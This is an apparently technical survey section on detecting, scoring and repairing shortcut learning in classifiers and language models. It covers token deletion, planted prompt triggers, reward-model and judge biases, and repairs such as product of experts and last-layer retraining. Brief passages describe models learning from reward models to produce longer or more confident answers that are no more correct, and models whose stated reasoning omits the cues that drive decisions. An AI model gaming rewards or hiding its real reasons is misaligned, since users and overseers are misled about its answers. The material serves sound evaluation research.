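The method of Haraguchi and colleagues assumes a classifier with a mask token, a fixed set of labels and known training data. An outside analyst studying a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has none of these. The user writes an instruction (the prompt), perhaps adds a few worked examples, and gets text back. The model can still follow a pattern such as "waiting" → negative, but the analyst needs a substitute for each step that finds and scores such patterns. The substitutes usually require more resources, and some give weaker evidence.

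### Deleting words instead of masking them

Input reduction needs both gradients and a mask token. Many companies offer their models only through an API, which takes in text and returns text, so outsiders can't compute gradients. The simplest substitute for gradients and mask tokens is to delete each word in turn and see how much the answers change. The output of these models is usually partly random, so the analyst has to run each version many times.

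Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2 this way on yes/no questions from CLADDER, a program that generates puzzles about cause and effect. They ran each full question 100 times, then deleted one token at a time and ran each shortened version 100 times. The model answered one full question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy to about 0%. On a nearly identical question about other variables, its accuracy was 8% on the full question, and deleting any one of many tokens raised it to almost 100%.

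This shows that the model is brittle, but not yet that it uses a shortcut. "Hard" changed the answer to only one question, and an inference pattern has to hold across many. To test whether it does, the analyst would collect other questions containing "hard" and calculate g. Small effects also need care. Clarke and colleagues label tokens in their chart if deleting them changes accuracy by at least 4 points, but when accuracy is near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of about 7 points even if the prompts are identical.

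For a 150-token question, their procedure takes 15,100 runs. Full input reduction would rank the tokens and then delete them cumulatively. This would take about 300 versions of the question, or 6,000 runs at 20 per version. Deleting 15 phrases instead of 150 tokens cuts this to about 600 runs, but then the smallest trigger it can find is a phrase.

Deletion also leaves broken sentences like those that Feng and colleagues studied. Infilling instead keeps the text grammatical by having a second language model replace the word with something neutral that fits. But the new word may also be a cue, or may change the correct label, so people have to check a sample. A word that matters under both deletion and infilling is a better candidate than one that matters under only one. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, gradients are available and only the masking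 needs a substitute.

### Turning answers into labels

Unlike a classifier, a generative model doesn't always return one of a fixed set of labels. It may write "Negative", "mostly negative" or a paragraph without a verdict, so the analyst needs a fixed rule that maps each reply to a label. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and read the answers as "Yes" or "No". In a task about drug use, they counted "current" and "past" as one label and "none" and "not applicable" as the other.

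The rule also has to cover replies that fit no label. Sakib and colleagues left these replies out when they counted the models' original errors, but counted them as errors after applying their correction method. Either choice can affect a severity score. If a cue makes a model refuse to answer, leaving out refusals hides the effect, so reporting refusals as a separate category is safer.

With an open-weight model, the analyst can read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly, which takes one run instead of many. But these probabilities can disagree with the answer the model then writes. In one group of errors that Sakib and colleagues examined, the model's internal preference before it wrote anything mostly favoured the correct answer, but the written answer was wrong. The written answer is the one to score if users will see it.

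### Choosing a reference distribution

Calculating IID precision requires data like the training data, but outsiders can't identify what most large models were trained on. The analyst can instead choose a labelled reference dataset, such as last year's customer messages, and calculate precision on that. A pattern that works on the reference data and fails elsewhere is still useful to know about. But the comparison can no longer show where the model learned the pattern, and a different reference dataset might give a different result.

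New test items don't rule out shortcuts if models have seen similar items from the same source. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions, which the models could hardly have memorised. But the generator's example questions have been public since 2023, and a model may have learned patterns from them. Four open models that had probably seen little of this material scored between 52% and 64%. After fine-tuning on 2,000 public examples, all four scored above 80%. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using features such as question length and the first two probabilities given. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% without step-by-step reasoning and 94% with it.

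On the second dataset, an independent set of causal questions called CounterBench, the GPT models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLADDER doesn't carry over. That may be right, but scores stayed near 50% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without reasoning, which could also be due to the questions or to the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. The random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79% on CounterBench, so surface features predict the answers there.

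In either case, a dataset like this is poorly suited to measuring severity. When overall accuracy is 50%, a trigger can have an OOD gap of −5 points only if the model does worse than guessing on the inputs that contain it. The analyst needs OOD data on which the model does fairly well overall.

### Cues in the instruction and the examples

A prompted model can also pick up a shortcut from the prompt. In in-context learning, the user includes a few labelled examples and the model follows them without further training. These examples are a small training set that the analyst can see in full, so "IID" has a clear meaning again.

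Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, used this to plant shortcuts in six models from the GPT-2 and OPT families. They gave each model four examples and added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to those with one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. The largest model, OPT-13B, classified 96% of film-review sentences correctly with ordinary prompts. Its accuracy fell by 21 points with the word and 34 with the sentence. The altered examples usually lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by less than 5 points, so the drop came mainly from the trigger appearing in both the examples and the test text.

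When the prompt had eight examples, putting the trigger in one of them hurt accuracy more than putting it in four. A trigger at the end also had a larger effect than one at the start or in a random position. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on such shortcuts more, but their results are mixed. On product reviews, the trigger sentence lowered accuracy by 35 points for OPT-13B and by 59 points for the much smaller OPT-2.7B.

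The instruction can also contain a cue. Sakib and colleagues changed the patient's gender in the prompt and left the discharge summary unchanged. Across 16 diseases that they treated as unrelated to gender, the share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5%, with the highest share for hypertension. Some of this could come from conflict between the two texts, for example if the summary says "he" and the prompt says the patient is a woman.

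Random variation can also look like an effect of the cue. If a model answers "Yes" to a prompt 90% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. When a model's answers vary, the analyst should subtract the rate of disagreement between runs of the same prompt from the share of answers that change after an edit.

To locate a cue, the analyst varies one part of the prompt at a time, including the order of the examples and the answer options. The number of runs grows quickly. Combining three wordings of the instruction, three sets of examples and two orders for the options gives 18 versions of each prompt.

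### A worked example of generality

Suppose that a company asks a language model to label product reviews as positive or negative, and an analyst wants g for the pattern "waiting" → negative. In this invented example, 200 reviews contain the word and the analyst runs each one 10 times with the company's own prompt and settings. If kᵢ of the m answers to review i are negative, then

g = (100/n) Σ (kᵢ/m),

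where n is the number of reviews. The results are as follows:

- 120 reviews get 10 negative answers out of 10.
- 40 reviews get 6 out of 10.
- 40 reviews get none.

That makes 1,440 negative answers out of 2,000, so g is 72. Of the other 560 answers, 500 are positive and 60 fit neither label. Leaving out those 60 would raise g to 74. Taking a majority vote for each review would raise it to 80, because the 40 divided reviews would all count as negative. If the company runs the model once per review, 72 describes what its customers will get.

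The 2,000 answers are not independent, because ten answers to one review tend to agree. The interval should therefore use the standard deviation s of the 200 percentages, which is 39 points here:

g ± 1.96 s/√n = 72 ± 5.4.

Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of ±2.0, which is far too narrow. Running each review only once would have given about ±6.2, so the nine extra runs per review narrowed the interval very little. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different reviews would have given about ±2.0. More runs per text are worthwhile when texts with the trigger are scarce, or when the analyst wants to compare edited versions of the same text.

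The analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of all reviews that the same prompt labels negative. If it is 36%, the lift is 72/36 = 2. Minimizing the model's randomness would reduce the number of runs needed, but the result would describe a different system from the one the company uses.

### Agreement between runs is not evidence of sound reasoning

Developers often treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign that the answer is reliable. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail when a shortcut produces the answer. The paper studies hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

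They first invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, employer and other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the program chose it at random. They trained small GPT-2-type models on texts about some of these people and applied several hallucination detectors, including measures of the model's uncertainty and probes of its internal state. As ρ rose, the detectors became much worse at recognising false answers. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about people not in the training texts also worked less well, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

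For real models, nobody outside the developers can set or observe ρ, so Wang, Dong and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models factual questions, ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. If Q is the set of Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in the question, and A is the set for the answer, the strength of the association is

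J = |Q ∩ A| / |Q ∪ A|.

Answers with a higher J were more consistent across the ten runs, and the models gave them higher confidence ratings. For the two smaller models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the 20% of questions with the highest J.

Wikipedia overlap is an imperfect substitute for ρ because names that often appear together are also familiar to the model, and familiarity could raise its confidence without any shortcut. The tests with invented people rule out this explanation, but only for small models. In the worked example, ten negative answers out of ten show that the model responds consistently, but not that it read the review correctly.

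### Testing models on known shortcuts

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on six shortcuts that earlier researchers had described. Their Shortcut Suite takes word overlap and two related cues from HANS. For the other three shortcuts, they altered 3,000 MNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the correct label unchanged. They added a true statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis, padded the text with phrases such as "and red is red", or rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with four kinds of prompt.

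| Prompt | Unaltered pairs | Negation added | Padding added | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 85.6% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| With three examples | 83.9% | 49.7% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81.3% | 58.3% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Examples and reasoning | 83.0% | 67.3% | 74.7% | 70.3% |

Adding negation lowered GPT-4's score by 31 points with a plain instruction and by 16 with both examples and reasoning. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the added text, since padding without negation lowered the score by 18 points with the plain instruction. The two additions differ in length and position, so subtracting one drop from the other would not isolate the effect of negation.

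Base rates matter for prompted models too, because a model that always answers "entailment" gets the same HANS scores as one that relies entirely on overlap. With examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the entailment pairs and 0% on the non-entailment pairs for all three cues. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 36%, close to the 33% it would get by answering "entailment" every time. LLaMA2-Chat-70B had nearly the same HANS scores but 58% accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a specific reliance on overlap is more plausible for that model.

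Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models use shortcuts more than smaller ones when they don't reason step by step. In the LLaMA2 family, this holds when the prompt includes examples. With a plain instruction, however, the 70-billion-parameter model got 54% of one kind of non-entailment pair right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got only 6%.

These models are all old now, but Clarke and colleagues tested current ones by removing information that a sound answer needs. When they removed the background conditions, the description of what causes what, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from guessing.

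Chance accuracy may be too low a baseline for the second test, because the causal structure alone settles the answer to some CLADDER questions. If X and Y both cause V and nothing else links them, changing X can't affect Y, whatever the probabilities are. A model that reasoned correctly could answer these questions without the numbers. In the first test, a model might reconstruct the missing causal structure from the variables' names. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a high CLADDER score demonstrates causal reasoning, but it doesn't show which cue the model used instead.

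### Preference data, reward models and judges

A language model can also learn shortcuts from the reward model used to train it. The reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards responses that people prefer. If the reward model gives credit for length or a confident tone, the language model may learn to write longer or more confident answers that are no more correct.

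*UNMASK* applied its search for rules to RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected responses in six categories. These are some of the patterns it found:

| Category | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, response with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apology in the response | Preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
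| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | Response over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

The main text of *UNMASK* reports the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its full list reports it for the narrower pattern in the first row. The number is also less precise than it looks. If every matching response was preferred, the odds ratio would be infinite, so 161 must reflect rounding or a small correction to the counts. With a common correction that adds a half to each count, 161 could be based on a couple of dozen responses. For apologies, the odds ratio and precision together imply that people preferred 89% of responses with an apology and about 24% of those without.

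These results describe only the benchmark, because *UNMASK* tested no reward model on it. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, so a good reward model should prefer many of these refusals too. Reward models often favour long responses, but people rejected more of the long ones in two categories here, so a reward model with that bias would lose points on this benchmark. To find a shortcut, an analyst would have to add an apology to both good and bad responses and check whether a reward model's ranking changes. Generating and checking the MNLI edits in *UNMASK* cost about $7, so this test need not be expensive.

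Three other projects worked with reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five biases chosen in advance: length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the model's behaviour. It took 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, generated possible explanations for each preference and filtered them with counterfactual edits. Six candidate biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. A sample of 50 pairs can easily miss rarer cues, so the model may well have other biases.

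*BiasReducer* (2026) uses the internal activity of five reward models to identify which attributes each model is sensitive to. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by their influence on the reward scores. This is close to a severity ranking, but a large influence on the score may be harmless if the preferred response stays the same or if the attribute actually improves the response.

Developers also prompt language models to act as judges that grade or compare responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* used such judges for part of its evaluation and warns that they may share the biases of the models they assess. If a reward model and a judge both favour bold text, the judge will give high scores to the responses the reward model favours for their bold text.

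For judges and reward models, the counterpart of generality is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the response containing the cue, counting only pairs where one response contains it and the other doesn't. The analyst should compare this with the same percentage for human readers. If a judge prefers the apologetic response in 80% of 500 pairs and people prefer it in 55%, the 25-point difference measures the problem better than the 80% alone. A judge should see each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first response doesn't affect the result.

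### Searching for unknown cues

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) is the broadest search for influences on a prompted model's own decisions. A second language model proposes concepts that might affect the decisions, and the program creates versions of each input that vary those concepts. It then tests whether the decisions change, and stops collecting data early when it can. The program discards any concept that the prompted model mentions in its step-by-step reasoning, because it aims to find influences that a reader of that reasoning would miss.

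Across seven models and three decision tasks, one method found the gender and race biases in hiring that researchers had already identified by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that manual work had not covered. Some of these influences may be reasonable, since a job can require good English. An analyst can't rely on a reasoning model's explanations to list the cues it uses. Effect sizes from a test that stops early tend to be too large, so a severity score should come from fresh data.

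The table separates the studies that search for cues from those that test cues chosen in advance.

| Study | Source of the cues | Models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Planted | GPT-2 and OPT | Accuracy lost when the cue misleads |
| Yuan and colleagues | Earlier research | GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and six others | Accuracy on altered texts |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | One kind of association, chosen in advance | GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two others | Consistency, confidence and failure of detectors |
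| Sakib and colleagues | Gender, chosen in advance | Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Share of answers that change |
| Clarke and colleagues | Search, by deleting tokens | GPT-5.2 | Change in accuracy on single questions |
| *UNMASK*, on RewardBench2 | Search, by a language model | None | Association with human preferences |
| *RewardExplainer* | Search, from a model's preferences | RM-Mistral-7B | Whether a proposed bias passes counterfactual filtering |
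| *BiasReducer* | Search, from internal activity | Five reward models | Influence on reward scores |
| *Biases in the Blind Spot* | Search, by a language model | Seven models | Whether decisions change |

Haraguchi and colleagues intended a severity score to show how widely a discovered cue controls a current model's answers and how much it lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data. None of these measures provides such a score. *BiasReducer* comes closest for reward models, but it measures the cue's influence without measuring error. The deletion test on GPT-5.2 comes closest for a prompted model, though it measures error one question at a time. For decisions such as hiring, accuracy may not be defined, because people disagree about the correct answer. In those cases, an analyst can report how often the cue changes the decision, but has to argue separately that it shouldn't.

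## Use the results to improve or judge robustness

An analyst with a ranked list of shortcuts can repair the classifier, compare it with other classifiers on inputs where the shortcuts lead to errors, or warn users about certain predictions. Most repairs change the training data or the model's weights, so only people who can retrain the model can make them.

### Masking the triggers

The simplest repair is to mask the triggers, which suits irrelevant words such as "Cuisinart". Wang and colleagues find such words by comparing datasets. They masked only the words that human annotators had confirmed as shortcuts, either in the training data before retraining, in the test inputs only, or in both. The table gives the accuracy (%) of sentiment models on reviews from a dataset they had not trained on.

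| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Test inputs masked | Training data masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

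Masking the training data raised accuracy in four of the six tests, and the average change across all six was 0.5 points. The largest gain, from 71.45% to 72.82%, was for the model trained on kitchen reviews and tested on film reviews. These percentages fit SST-2's usual validation set of 872 sentences. The gain would then be 12 more sentences classified correctly, so some of it could be chance. Masking only the test inputs avoids retraining, but it lowered accuracy in four of the six tests.

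Wang and colleagues also looked at kitchen reviews that contain a shortcut word. After training on masked data, the model corrected about 24% of the original model's errors on these reviews (their table prints 0.24, apparently a fraction). But its accuracy on all these reviews stayed at 99.15%, so it must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide trade-offs like this. Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group of inputs it handles worst, can lead to a different conclusion than the accuracy gap between groups.

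Wang and colleagues masked gendered words when training a model to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians'. The difference in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.48 points to 0.86, but only because accuracy on women's biographies fell from 99.50% to 92.40%. Accuracy on men's biographies also fell, from 94.02% to 93.26%. Worst-group accuracy therefore dropped from 94.02% to 92.40%. Masking the words at test time as well left a gap of 4.60 points but gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 94.46%.

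An analyst can judge a model's reliance on a trigger by grouping examples by correct label and whether they contain the trigger, then finding the group with the lowest accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the model correctly classified 40% of positive reviews containing "waiting" and at least 72% of every other group. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 40% on both restaurant and book reviews, although its OOD gap was +13 points on one and −17 on the other.

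The worst group is often small, so its score is noisy. *UNMASK* divides MNLI's validation pairs by label and by whether they contain a negation. The hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation, has only 87 pairs. BERT's accuracy on it was 62%, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way.

### Balancing the training data

Balancing breaks the link between a trigger and a label in the training data. If 90 reviews with "waiting" are negative and 10 are positive, a developer can drop 80 of the negative ones or give each positive one nine times the weight. Either way, the model has only 10 positive reviews with "waiting" to learn from.

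Joshi and colleagues warn that balancing works differently for irrelevant and necessary features. They studied "!!" at the end of an MNLI hypothesis as the irrelevant feature and word overlap as the necessary one. For each feature, they split the training pairs into two groups and made the three labels equally common in each. With overlap, the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words in one group and less than 20% in the other. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both.

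With "!!", accuracy was similar in both groups. With overlap, the model trained on the high group did much worse on the low group, especially on entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing only that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

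This test is harsher than ordinary balancing, which keeps both groups in the training data. It still shows that equal label counts don't guarantee equal accuracy when the feature is necessary. The model also needs enough examples of how the feature combines with the rest of the text.

### Two repairs that work on different tasks

Product of experts (PoE) makes a model learn less from examples that shortcuts already solve. A small model first learns to predict labels from the shortcuts alone. While the main model trains, PoE multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

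Suppose the main model gives three labels equal probability, while the small model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label. It is 0.22 if the correct label is contradiction and 2.30 if it is neutral, so the main model learns mostly from cases where the shortcut misleads. At test time, the program uses only the main model. PoE can suit necessary features, because it leaves them visible and pushes the model to learn what else the label depends on.

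Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses balanced groups to retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into label scores. It suits cues that the network already represents separately from the real evidence.

*UNMASK* uses a language model to write shortcuts as code, then runs the code on the training data to form these groups, so nobody has to label them by hand. The table gives results for BERT, averaged over three training runs. The CivilComments column is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, two for each of eight identities: the toxic comments that mention it and the non-toxic ones.

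| Repair | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.41% | 58.97% |
| DFR | No improvement | 71.84% |
| DFR groups, whole network retrained | 56.84% | 67.03% |
| PoE | 63.84% | 65.96% |
| PoE with extra weight for rare groups | 64.99% | 64.66% |

The best repair for HANS raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. BERT still got only 19% and 35% of the misleading items right in two of the three HANS categories. RoBERTa started with higher accuracy and gained only 4.08 points.

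Longer training might have produced much of BERT's improvement. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached their 62.5% on HANS without any information about shortcuts. *UNMASK* trained its baseline for at most 5 epochs with much larger batches, which by the published settings means about 1,900 weight updates, compared with up to 245,000 for Tu and colleagues. *UNMASK* doesn't test whether PoE helps a model trained for that long.

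On CivilComments, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.87 points and lowered average accuracy from 92.59% to 90.99%. Earlier researchers reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy using DFR with hand-labelled groups, so code written by a language model can replace hand-labelling here.

*UNMASK* offers a likely reason why the best repair differs between CivilComments and MNLI. In CivilComments, the main shortcut links mentions of identities to the toxic label, and BERT's representations already separate toxic comments from harmless ones fairly well. A new last layer can therefore give the identity words less weight. In MNLI, the shortcuts involve all three labels and relations between two sentences. If the network hasn't learned to represent who did what to whom, no last layer can recover that information. This can't be the whole explanation, because retraining the whole network on the balanced groups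 still did worse on HANS than PoE.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts to test the limits of last-layer retraining. They removed negative reviews containing "book" and positive reviews containing "movie" from a set of Amazon reviews. RoBERTa trained on the remaining reviews scored 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing either word, while a model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6%. Retraining the first model's last layer on all the unfiltered reviews raised its score to 88.9%, and using 5% of them raised it to 83.1%.

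Fine-tuning had moved "movie" close to words such as "disappointing" in the model's representations, which may be why training a new last layer couldn't undo all the damage. Chew and colleagues did better by limiting how much fine-tuning can change the pretrained network. Their best version freezes the network and trains only some added input vectors and the last layer. It reached 92.9% without using unfiltered reviews or a list of shortcuts.

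### Erasing a feature from the representation

Some methods try to remove all trace of a feature from the model's internal representations. This is safe for irrelevant features but can be very harmful for necessary ones.

An artificial task used by Joshi and colleagues shows why. A sequence is labeled 1 if its first two symbols match or it contains the symbol 2, but not both. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the presence of a 2 alone gives no information about the label, but a model that can't detect the 2 can do no better than chance.

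RoBERTa models trained on MNLI showed a similar effect. The experiment used a method that repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use to recover a given feature. After about 300 rounds it had largely removed word overlap, and accuracy dropped sharply on the affected minority, such as non-entailment pairs with high overlap. Removing "!!" had little effect.

The results of *UNMASK* fit this warning. Erasing the MNLI shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. Erasing opinion words from a model trained on IMDB lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 92.07% to 72.22%. On CivilComments, where most of the rules concern identity words, erasing the features raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 65.41%.

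An analyst therefore shouldn't judge a repair by whether the feature has disappeared from the representations. Joshi and colleagues could recover overlap from them with 90.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 91.5% after balancing. A model that has learned how overlap combines with other evidence still has to represent overlap.

### When simple word counts do better

*UNMASK* also repeated its CivilComments repairs using the ten insults with the highest PMI. With DFR, worst-group accuracy was 64.80% for these words and 71.84% for the rules written by a language model. With PoE, the words did better, at 69.34% compared with 65.96% for the rules.

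The reversal reflects a trade-off, since suppressing the link between identities and toxicity reduced false alarms but let more toxic comments through. For all eight identities, PoE with the rules was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones than the average of three simpler ways of finding shortcuts. Averaged over the 16 groups, accuracy was 77.64% with the rules, 78.07% with the PMI words and 77.67% with no repair, so PoE mostly moved errors from one group to another. Moderators who mainly want to avoid removing harmless comments about minorities might still prefer the rules.

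### Warning users

If retraining isn't possible, the model's operator can flag predictions that match a harmful pattern for a person to check. This works for both necessary and irrelevant features because it doesn't change the model. The flag should require both the trigger and the label, since the evidence is about the two together.

How much the flag helps depends on the pattern's OOD precision. In the earlier invented example, the model wrongly classifies 2,800 of 10,000 reviews. It labels 150 reviews containing "waiting" as negative, and 60 of those labels are wrong. Checking all 150 would correct 60 errors, while checking 150 reviews at random would correct about 42. The operator should compare the flag with a simpler rule, such as checking the predictions with the lowest confidence.

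### Does severity predict the benefit of repair?

It seems natural to repair the highest-scoring shortcuts first. None of the repair experiments above tested whether this recovers the most OOD accuracy, because they repaired several shortcuts together. Their results give reasons to doubt it:

- *UNMASK* measured how much each repair reduced the effect of removing the shortcuts from a text. DFR reduced it by 62% and PoE by 52%, but only PoE improved accuracy on HANS. The comparison is rough, because the PoE figure varied widely between runs and a less confident model can show smaller effects without relying less on shortcuts.
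- PoE with the PMI words raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 60.49% in a single run. Single words can't express the overlap that HANS tests, yet they produced about 70% of the gain that PoE achieved with the overlap rules included.
- Chew and colleagues scored how far fine-tuning had shifted the sentiment of the words nearest to "movie" in the model's representations. One of their repairs left a score of 2.28 and an accuracy of 85.7% on the reviews with planted words. Another left a higher score, 4.83, but reached 91.3%.

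The benefit also depends on how easily the model can learn the correct rule. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on two test sets designed so that word-overlap shortcuts fail. On HANS, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, the models struggled to reach 90% even with about 12,000 training examples. Two equally severe shortcuts could therefore need very different amounts of data to fix.

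A direct test would use perhaps 20 patterns covering the full range of severity, and some equally common words that show no gap. The researchers would score them on one half of the OOD data. For each pattern, they would retrain the model with only that pattern repaired, using the same method and training time, and measure the gain on the other half. They would then calculate the rank correlation between severity and gain. With 20 patterns and no real relationship, Kendall's τ would fall between about −0.32 and 0.32 roughly 95% of the time, so only a value outside that range would be good evidence of a relationship. Comparing several severity scores, and trigger frequency alone, would show which is most useful for deciding what to repair.

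The main difficulty is that most single repairs can change overall accuracy only slightly. By the earlier estimate, "been" → neutral lowers accuracy by 0.24 points, while the standard deviation of BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 0.35 points across the training runs in *UNMASK*. With that much variation, the researchers would need about 33 runs with the repair and 33 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.24-point gain. They would need fewer runs if they measured the gain only on inputs that contain the trigger, where it would be larger. Repairing patterns in batches would also reduce the number of runs. For example, they could repair the top ten and compare the gain with that from repairing ten chosen at random.

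### Why some of the OOD gap would remain

Chew and colleagues' best repair recovered 94% of the accuracy lost to the planted shortcuts. That was possible because their training and test reviews differed only in the planted bias. Natural training and test data differ in many other ways. After Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts, their model trained on kitchen reviews scored 98.60% on electronics reviews but only 72.82% on film reviews.

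Some of the remaining loss probably comes from vocabulary. Kitchen reviews give a model few chances to learn that "heartfelt" and "thought-provoking" are praise. A change of topic can also change what a word implies, since "unpredictable" may be praise for a plot but not for a toaster. Removing a shortcut doesn't help in either case, because the model still lacks the knowledge it needs. Training on a few hundred labelled film reviews would show how much of the loss comes from this missing knowledge.

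The same is true of harder reasoning. In *UNMASK*, PoE raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 11 points, but on SNLI only from 80.09% to 80.24%. On the three rounds of ANLI, the repaired model scored between 23% and 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model gains little on SNLI by ignoring MNLI's cues because SNLI shares many of them, and ANLI's pairs are deliberately difficult.

Label conventions can also differ. Haraguchi and colleagues counted every three-star Amazon review as neutral, but a customer may give three stars to a product and write only praise. A sentiment model that correctly labels that review positive will be marked wrong. To estimate this loss, an analyst can have people relabel a sample of the OOD data using the rules of the training set. If the new labels differ from the old ones on 10% of the sample, a model that follows the training rules perfectly will score 90%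 against the old labels.
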